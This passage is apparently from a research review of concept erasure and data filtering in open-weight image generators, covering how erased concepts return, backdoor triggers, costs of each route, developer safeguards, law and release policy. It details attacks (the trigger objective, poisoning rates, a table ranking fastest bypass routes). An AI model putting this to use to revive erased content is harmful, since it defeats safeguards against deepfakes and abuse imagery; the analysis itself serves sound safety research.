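The method of Aladawi and colleagues takes about 6 minutes, compared with roughly 2 hours for Meta-Unlearning. It runs a short extra round of training on a model that already has a concept erased. Before this training, it records the network's internal values for things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs if the concept is golf balls, and finds the main directions in which those values vary. It then removes the part of each training update that lies along those directions. If the only such direction is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

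After this treatment, it took about four times as many pictures to bring golf balls back. Choosing things that look like golf balls worked better than choosing other sports balls, which only doubled the number. For Van Gogh's style, the highest recognition rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%. The paper counts this as complete protection because it is below the paper's 30% threshold for a revival, but the rate was about 5% before fine-tuning. The treatment made no difference for golf balls erased with ESD-x.

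The paper also presents the restriction on updates as a guarantee that later fine-tuning cannot undo the erasure, but the golf ball results contradict this. The developer applies the restriction only during the extra training, and nothing in the released file makes a user's software apply it. Any protection therefore has to come from the weights that the extra training produces.

### Concepts hidden behind a trigger

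An attacker can also prepare a way to recover a concept before a developer erases it. *Erased but Not Forgotten: How Backdoors Compromise Concept Erasure* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, ICML 2026; not the similarly titled ReFlux paper) describes this attack. The attacker trains a model to treat a trigger, such as a nonsense word, as another name for the concept, then publishes the model. The developer downloads it, erases the concept and releases the result. The trigger may still produce the concept, because the developer doesn't know the trigger exists.

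In the strongest version, the attacker trains the model to reduce

‖ε_original(x, c) − ε(x, trigger)‖²

where c is the concept. Two further terms keep the model's behaviour unchanged for other prompts and for the empty prompt, so that ordinary tests don't reveal the change. For garbage trucks, the nonsense word would produce the same noise predictions as "garbage truck". After the developer erases "garbage truck", the nonsense word may still lead to one.

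Braun and colleagues tested six erasure methods, including the robust methods RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn. The strongest version of their attack brought back erased objects in 72% of cases on average and up to 94%, and celebrities' faces in up to 82.5%. An attacker without access to the weights can publish mislabelled pictures that end up in a training set, which brought back objects in up to 93% of cases and faces in up to 80%.

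A trigger resembles a learned word, except that the attacker does the training before the erasure and the user needs no search afterwards. An attacker who only wants pictures gains little from a trigger, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the erasure. The danger is greater for a company that erases a concept from someone else's model and runs it as a service, because anyone who knows the trigger can type it into the website. Researchers could also plant a trigger to test whether an erasure method removes a known hidden route to the concept. The six methods in these tests often failed to remove it.

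### Leaving the concept out of the training data

Filtering removes pictures from the training set before the model learns from them. To help prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material, child-safety organizations advise developers to remove pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. Several large companies have pledged to follow such recommendations.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than twenty automated ways to find children in captioned pictures, and the best found 94% of the children. They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public collections. As a lawful proxy for abuse material, they asked the generators for a child wearing glasses, which also combines a filtered concept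 with one that stays in the data, and had human raters judge the pictures.

Filtering made the proxy only modestly harder to produce, since at most 12 prompts were enough to succeed with high probability. Fine-tuning a filtered model on pictures of children removed the remaining advantage, and the researchers showed that fine-tuning can work even when the filter has missed nothing. They conclude that current filters give limited protection to models that a company keeps on its servers and none to open-weight models.

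### What each route costs

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty as the time an attacker needs:

time = t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time spent adapting the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of tries needed to succeed with a chosen probability α. If each try succeeds independently with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, and Q is the smallest n for which this reaches α. Suppose an edited model draws a garbage truck in 20% of tries. The chance of getting at least one garbage truck is 94.5% in 13 tries and 95.6% in 14, so Q is 14 for α = 95%.

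The same calculation gives a rough comparison of the ways to get a picture of a garbage truck from an ESD model. The success rates for ordinary prompts and the learned word come from Pham and colleagues, and those for fine-tuning and the unedited model come from Liu and Zhang. The comparison uses 1.34 seconds per picture, the time measured earlier on an H100.

| Route | Needed besides the edited model | Preparation | Success per try (%) | Tries for 95% | Total time |
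| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt, repeated | nothing | none | 0.8 | 373 | 8 minutes |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | one picture | none, but each try takes 26–39 minutes | 24 | 11 | 5–7 hours |
| Learned word | example pictures | up to 30 minutes (estimate) | 57.0 | 4 | up to 30 minutes |
| DreamBooth | a few pictures | 4 minutes | 41.0 | 6 | 4 minutes |
| Reversed ESD | probably the original model | 6 minutes | 77.8 | 2 | 6 minutes |
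| Unedited model | a download | none | 78.8 | 2 | 3 seconds |

The estimate for the learned word is based on STEREO, where learning such words takes up most of the half-hour run. The times also come from different graphics cards and exclude the work of checking images, so only the large differences are meaningful.

When the unedited model is public, downloading it is by far the fastest route. Of the other routes, fine-tuning has no great advantage for a single picture. Someone who repeats the ordinary request would probably get a garbage truck within minutes, without needing any pictures or technical skill. How well this works depends heavily on the edit. The plain request never worked on Liu and Zhang's ESD model, but it worked 6.2% of the time on the one Beerens and colleagues tested, which would reduce the tries needed from 373 to 47.

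Fine-tuning is faster when the user wants many pictures, because the preparation happens only once. A hundred pictures of garbage trucks would take about 12,500 ordinary tries, or more than four and a half hours. After reversed ESD, they would take about 130 tries and nine minutes, including the training. On Flux, the steering method RevAm needs 2.4 minutes per prompt and CSR needs 5 minutes per concept, so CSR is faster for three or more prompts on the same concept.

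Fine-tuning also preserves picture quality better than prompt searches do. Liu and Zhang found that after fine-tuning reversed ESD, the model's pictures closely resembled the original model's, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt search, often distorts pictures on Flux. The cost formula doesn't apply to noise inversion, because the user already has the picture that it reproduces.

An attacker who has the weights and wants images therefore rarely needs inference-time search, though a fast search can be competitive. The search is more useful for judging whether an edit removed the concept, and for finding readable prompts that also work on models whose weights the attacker can't change.

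Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence for an open-weight model should make t₁ comparable to the compute needed to train from scratch. The filtered retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 GPU-hours, 1.5 million times as long as six minutes of reversed ESD. A defence that quadruples the fine-tuning required barely narrows that gap.

### What filtering does that editing does not

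Editing has to suppress or destroy a concept the model has already learned, and unrelated fine-tuning may restore it. Such fine-tuning can't restore the concept in a perfectly filtered model, which never learned it. To generate the concept with a filtered model, a user must supply it through pictures or a detailed input, or build it from related concepts. This is consistent with the weak results of textual inversion on rare film characters.

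Filtering can also leave attackers without a reference model, because a developer who trains only the filtered version has no unfiltered one to release. CSR, Prompting4Debugging and RECORD all need the original model's predictions, so they would have no target to match. Editing offers the same benefit only if the developer never publishes the original.

Fine-tuning is still easy, because image generators are good at learning new things from a few examples, and a model that already draws lorries, bins and streets needs to learn little more to draw a garbage truck. Imperfect detection weakens filtering further, since a detector that finds 94% of the relevant pictures leaves 60,000 out of every million of them in the training set.

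Even if a perfect detector found every picture showing an unwanted combination of concepts, removing those pictures would not be enough, because generators can combine concepts they learned separately. For example, a model can draw a child wearing glasses after seeing children without glasses and adults with them. To prevent a combination, the developer has to remove one of its concepts entirely, which takes away far more than the combination itself. In the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, models trained without pictures of children also became worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when the prompt asked for a woman or a mother. An earlier project removed all people from its training data, and its developers could not get the resulting model to draw people. Few users would accept such a model as a general-purpose generator.

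## Released models in practice and the choices for release policy

Most erasure experiments were done on Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights anyone can download. A company with a new model is in a better position because it can tune the weights before anyone outside has a copy. Black Forest Labs, Krea, Ideogram and Nvidia all released open-weight image generators in late 2025 or 2026, but they differ in what they do before release and how much they disclose about it.

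### What developers do before release

Black Forest Labs, the developer of Flux, gives a fairly detailed account of its safeguards in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Before training, the company removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, along with known child abuse material that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, helps it identify. After training, it fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, both in new pictures and in edits of uploaded ones. Its licences for the most capable open models require users to run filters, which it supplies. After release, it looks for misuse and sends takedown requests to websites and businesses. The account doesn't give the fine-tuning objective, so outsiders can't tell whether the method resembles ESD, AlignGuard or neither.

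Before releasing the five open models of its FLUX.2 family, Black Forest Labs had an outside firm, Cinder, attack them and several competitors with about 3,800 prompts. These included direct requests for forbidden content and requests disguised by a harmless context, scrambled spelling, or a description built from individually harmless features. Human labellers judged the results. The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, and safety tuning had removed 77% to 98% of the failures found in earlier versions.

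Ratings from human judges at an outside firm are better evidence than results from a developer's own detector. But Black Forest Labs gives the failure rates only relative to Hunyuan Image 3.0, the worst model in the comparison, and even after a large relative improvement, a persistent user may still be able to get the picture they want. Suppose safety tuning cuts the rate at which a model draws a garbage truck from 2% of pictures to 0.2%. A user then needs about 1,500 tries instead of 150 for a 95% chance of getting one. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports about four seconds per picture for a newer open model on a top gaming card. At that speed, 1,500 tries take about an hour and forty minutes, compared with ten minutes for 150.

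All the attacks that the company lists are prompts, some with uploaded pictures, so the results don't cover optimized embeddings or starting noises. Black Forest Labs also acknowledges that the evaluation couldn't measure resistance to fine-tuning. It expects its models to be harder to fine-tune for misuse than others, because an attacker would need more expertise, data and computing power. Filtering may well make such fine-tuning somewhat harder. But the company also promotes its models for fine-tuning, and a model that easily learns a customer's products will probably learn other things easily too. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* calls that model ideal for fine-tuning, and the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein launched with support for training adapters.

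Licences are meant to cover some of what tuning misses. Black Forest Labs' non-commercial licence makes content filtering a condition of use. The company says it may contact known deployers of FLUX.2 [dev] to check that they filter pictures or review them by hand, but it can't check deployers it doesn't know about. People must accept the terms before downloading the model from the company's own page, while Unsloth's *FLUX.2 dev* offers an exact copy, still covered by the licence, without that step.

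Black Forest Labs releases the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] 4B models under the Apache 2.0 licence and only encourages users to add filters. The base model's card lists forbidden uses, including harassment and non-consensual intimate pictures, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the licence. Apache 2.0 doesn't limit what people may use a model for, so the list has little contractual force.

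Krea published two versions of its Krea 2 model, Raw and Turbo, in June 2026. According to Krea (2026), Turbo received further training after the base stage, and Raw is the model from before that training. If Krea added any protection during the further training, Raw lacks it, and users can download the less protected version instead of attacking Turbo. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) lists five kinds of picture that the developers left out of the training data, such as duplicates and AI-generated pictures. The list is about quality, variety and bias and doesn't mention sexual content, though Krea may remove illegal material in a separate step.

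Krea's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the downloaded weights to make child abuse material. *Krea 2 Turbo MLX*, an unofficial conversion of the model, quotes a licence clause requiring users to run "reasonable and appropriate" content filters. So Krea, like Black Forest Labs, relies partly on users to install a safeguard that they could leave out.

Ideogram released version 4.0 of its model in the same month. Ideogram (2026) tells business customers that the weights, their fine-tuned versions and every request stay on their own infrastructure. This protects companies' data, but it also prevents Ideogram from seeing misuse. Nvidia, which hosts one of the FLUX.2 models, puts the responsibility for safeguards on users and advises them to add content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls (NVIDIA, *flux.2-klein-4b*). Kowalski (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image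 Weights for Research* that Nvidia also released the weights of its own generator, Nemotron-Labs-Image, for research and evaluation.

Stability AI tried filtering much earlier, when it trained the Stable Diffusion 2 models without the pictures that an automatic score marked as most explicit. Creţu and colleagues note that researchers later got sexually explicit pictures from those models anyway.

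The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, found no list of data sources, no training code and no paper for FLUX.2 [dev]. Outsiders can test how the released model responds, but they can't check how many unwanted pictures the filters missed.

### How people misuse released models

Much of the available evidence on misuse concerns sexual images of real people and of children. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from hotlines and surveys. In the first half of 2025, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 440,000 reports about AI-generated material related to child exploitation, compared with 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. In a US survey, one in 17 teenagers said they had been a victim of deepfake nudes.

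The survey figure is easier to interpret than the hotline figure. Hotline reports don't count individual images or offenders, and their steep rise may partly reflect changes in what companies look for and report. Neither figure shows which models people used, or how they used them.

Kale and colleagues report that offenders fine-tune open models on their own computers, using software with a graphical interface, and that "nudifying" apps are also built on open models. Creţu and colleagues report that some offenders prompt a model directly and others adapt it first. They describe the early Stable Diffusion models, whose unedited weights are public, as popular for this kind of abuse. Some web services now let customers adapt a model to a particular person without coding or needing the weights.

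Neither group describes offenders optimizing an embedding, a starting noise or a denoising path to undo an erasure. Some may still do this, since a finished picture may not reveal how it was made. But its absence from the reports would make sense, because offenders can instead fine-tune a model in minutes or use an older model that needs no attack. If they do prefer these easier methods, an edit that resisted every inference-time search would do little by itself to reduce this kind of misuse.

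The searches could matter more in other settings, such as preparing prompts for a hosted copy of the model. Also, if a developer promised a painter that a model could no longer imitate the painter's work, and a search brought the style back, the developer would have broken that promise even if few people ever ran such a search.

### The law on making, testing and releasing

Kale and colleagues explain that intentionally generating child abuse material is illegal in the US, even to test a model. Their paper sets out what different groups may do, mainly from a US perspective.

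| Group | May hold the material | May use hashes | May train software on it | May generate it for a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Police are therefore allowed to run the decisive test, but Kale and colleagues say police may lack the money or expertise to do so. Developers either test stand-ins, such as the child wearing glasses in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues, or avoid this kind of test. Black Forest Labs reports that Cinder's labellers looked for potential abuse material, but doesn't say in which country or under what legal arrangement the tests took place.

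The same restrictions limit robust erasure. STEREO learns words from example pictures, and Meta-Unlearning simulates fine-tuning on the concept it is meant to remove. Ordinary developers can't lawfully do either with abuse material. UCE needs only text, but they still can't check the result by prompting the edited model for the forbidden pictures. They therefore can't run the strictest tests on abuse material, where failure would be worst, and a method's success at erasing garbage trucks is weak evidence that it would work there.

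Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions run such tests securely. In November 2025, the British government proposed a similar amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let authorised developers and child-protection organisations test models. The bill would also make it a crime to possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce child abuse material. That offence targets specially adapted models, not general-purpose generators that someone could adapt.

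For sexual deepfakes of adults, the main laws deal with the people who make or share them:

- **United States:** The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
- **United Kingdom:** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further back in the process. In England and Wales, it makes creating such a picture, or asking someone else to create it, an offence.
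- **European Union:** A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the sharing of manipulated intimate material without consent.

None of these offences depends on whether the developer erased anything from the model.

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It relaxes some other documentation duties for free and open-source models, but not this one. In the official template, providers are asked to describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, and they may keep details secret. In Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers FLUX 3, the company says it follows applicable laws and best practices through "preprocessing, deduplication and filtering" and links to its policy.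 The description includes no estimate of how many unwanted images remain in the training set, which has more than a billion images.

Black Forest Labs also publishes a training-data disclosure under a California law. Neither kind of disclosure requires a developer to test whether a suppressed concept can return.

### Withholding or staging the weights

A developer who publishes weights has to anticipate attacks that nobody has invented yet. STEREO held up well against text-side attacks, but it held up less well when Xiang and colleagues searched the starting noise instead. A developer who had released a STEREO model based on the earlier results couldn't have taken it back. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this problem with its own releases, saying that no developer can withdraw every copy of a model after discovering a weakness.

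This is the main argument for keeping high-risk models on a company's servers, at least at first. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* distinguishes between open weights, restricted hosted access and closed development, and a developer can move through these in stages. While the model is hosted, the developer can repair weaknesses that outsiders find by attacking it. Black Forest Labs already does something similar. It offers the full FLUX 3 Image model through its own service and commercial licences but publishes the weights of the smaller Klein version.

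Staged release works best against weaknesses that testers can find through the hosted service. It reveals less about fine-tuning, unless the developer also gives some testers the weights. Fine-tuning is already known to defeat the edit, so developers don't need to wait for a better attack to find that out. If the return of a concept would be intolerable, the consistent policy is to withhold any model that could easily learn it, however well the edit performs. For many concepts, that would rule out releasing nearly every capable image generator.

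Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Almost everything researchers know about whether erasure works comes from models whose weights they could download, and local users would lose the privacy and control that Ideogram advertises. These drawbacks are hard to justify if an equally capable unedited model is already public.

### Requiring filtering before training

A filtering rule would require developers to remove a concept from the training data before the model learns it. The fact that edits to a trained model can be reversed strengthens the case for such a rule, because unrelated fine-tuning can't bring back something the model never learned.

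A rule that bans only a forbidden combination would not account for a model's ability to produce that combination from its parts. Kale and colleagues trained diffusion models on images of people with blonde hair and images of people wearing glasses, but none of people with both. Given enough examples, the models could draw blonde people in glasses. They leave open whether new designs could let a model learn two concepts and still block their combination.

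A rule would also need a way to check compliance. The EU summary can't do this, because a provider can answer with one sentence. An inspector could instead run a detector on a random sample of the training data. If the detector found 20 pictures that the filter should have removed in a sample of 100,000, a collection of a billion would contain about 200,000 of them, plus any the detector missed. This check would show how well the developer filtered the data, but it wouldn't protect the released model against someone who later supplies the missing pictures.

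### Judging only the added risk

Robin Rombach, who co-invented latent diffusion and now runs Black Forest Labs, argued for openness in a speech to G7 leaders in June 2026. Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026) presents the speech as a call to make open and responsible development the norm. On a podcast from a16z, an investor in the company, its lawyers argued that restricting access to general-purpose technology should be a last resort.

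Their best argument concerns what a release adds. A person who wants a forbidden picture will take the easiest route that any public model offers, so the difficulty they face is

difficulty = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where each c is the cost of getting the picture from one model. A new model makes misuse easier only if its cost is lower than the current minimum. In the earlier comparison, a garbage truck took three seconds with the unedited Stable Diffusion and about six minutes with an edited copy that someone had fine-tuned. Publishing the edited copy therefore adds almost nothing to that risk, even though its erasure fails.

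The availability of an unedited model from 2022 becomes less relevant as new models improve, because the old model is no substitute if a user wants a more realistic picture or a convincing edit of a photograph. FLUX 3 Image Klein, for example, offers 4K pictures and image editing on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. A new model should be compared with the easiest existing way to get a picture of the same quality.

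Estimates of the effort needed to bypass a model's safeguards should also cover fine-tuning, the method people actually use. Black Forest Labs tested its models and competitors' models with prompts and found a large advantage for its own, but it didn't compare them after fine-tuning. If ten minutes of training brought all of them to the same level, the advantage would do little to stop a determined offender, though it would still protect against casual requests. Developers could test this by running the same fine-tuning on every model in the comparison, using a harmless concept.

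The choice of baseline also affects developers' incentives. If every developer may match the least safe public model, one careless release lowers the standard for all later ones. A regulator could instead compare a new model with the safest one of similar quality. That would still take existing substitutes into account without rewarding developers for someone else's mistake.

### Acting on sites, apps and offenders

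When edits to a model are reversible, action against misuse is attractive because closing a nudifying service or prosecuting someone who shares a deepfake doesn't depend on a robust edit. Black Forest Labs points to hosting sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI, which it says continue to improve their moderation of unlawful adapters. Kale and colleagues find enforcement by hosting platforms uneven, and they want regulators to examine what the makers of fine-tuning software do to prevent misuse.

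Removing an adapter or an app makes misuse less convenient, which may stop many people who couldn't adapt a model themselves. It can't stop someone who already has the files and works in private. Removal may also come too late for the person shown in the image, especially in blackmail, where an offender can do harm without publishing anything.

Watermarks and signed labels could help investigators tell generated pictures from photographs. The code for FLUX.2 includes an example of an invisible watermark, but a user who runs the model can skip that code, just as early Stable Diffusion users could switch off the safety checker. Kale and colleagues therefore call for marks that survive tampering, including by designing models that get much worse if someone fine-tunes them to remove the mark. These marks face the same problem as erasure, because they have to survive in weights that the user controls.

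These positions are partly compatible. Filtering and safety tuning are sensible precautions for a model that a developer has already decided to release, but given the evidence on reversibility, neither is a good reason to release one that would otherwise be too dangerous. When deciding whether to release a model, developers should assume that a motivated user can fine-tune it. Action against sites and offenders is necessary either way, because capable open models are already in circulation.

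### Hosted models fail too

A company that hosts its model can check prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images with filters that users can't remove. Users also can't supply their own embeddings or set the intermediate latents unless the company lets them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes safeguards that build on the previous version's and add protections for new risks.

Safeguards on hosted models still fail. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) summarises an Ars Technica report from October about a method that got nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models with some consistency. The summary gives no success rates, so it is unclear from it whether these models resist prompts better than the ones Chin and colleagues tested in 2023.

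A company that hosts a model can limit how long an attack works by adding it to its filters, retraining the model, or suspending an account, and every user gets the change at once. A developer of open weights can publish a repaired version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it, so the attack works for as long as copies exist.

Black Forest Labs says that standard moderation can nearly eliminate the failures that remain after its safety tuning. That may be true on the company's own servers and for businesses that run the filters, but it doesn't apply to private users who leave them out, because safety tuning is then the only safeguard.

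### What a developer could truthfully claim

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users couldn't circumvent their edit even with access to the model's weights. Black Forest Labs is more cautious about its own tuning, saying that it "can help" prevent misuse but that there are "no silver bullets". This claim is easier to defend, but so weak that almost no test could contradict it. A useful claim would specify the concept and the attacker's access and effort.

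Creţu and colleagues explain why no developer can promise complete safety. It would require showing that no combination of prompt and starting noise works, and there are far too many to try. Current theory can't prove it either. Even a perfect score on ordinary prompts leaves some doubt. If an edited model draws no garbage trucks in n independent pictures, the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

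p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3/n when n is large. For 500 pictures, it is 0.6%, or one garbage truck in every 167 pictures. For 3,800 pictures, it is 0.08%. These limits hold only for prompts like the ones in the test, not for optimized ones.

| Possible claim about garbage trucks | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| "Ordinary requests rarely produce them." | Rates over many prompts, synonyms and starting noises, beside those of the unedited model |
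| "Our searches didn't recover them within 100 GPU-hours." | Adaptive searches over prompts, embeddings, noise and the denoising path, all of which work on the unedited model |
| "Fine-tuning took at least an hour to restore them." | The fastest of several training methods, with the pictures and computing power it needed |
| "This release makes them no easier to get." | The same attacks on the best public alternatives, at equal picture quality |
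| "The model can't produce them." | No available test |

The claim about fine-tuning would be false for the ESD and UCE models that Liu and Zhang tested, which took only minutes to restore. The claim about added risk could still be true of these models, because the unedited version is public. A developer could honestly make one claim without the other, as long as the announcement doesn't shorten both to "safe".

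A test report should give counts as well as percentages, along with the number of tries each attack had. It should state which weights the edit changed and whether an unedited version is available, since swapping the text encoder or downloading an older file can make the other results irrelevant. People should check a sample of the detector's results, including images it did not flag. The report should also show how the edit affected similar concepts, so that readers can tell whether a model edited to remove garbage trucks can still draw other trucks.

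For abuse material, a developer can report how the model handles lawful stand-ins, how well the filters worked and what any authorised tester found, but should make clear which results come from stand-ins. Because old copies of the model stay in use, the developer should also date the report and add later attacks to it, including successful ones.
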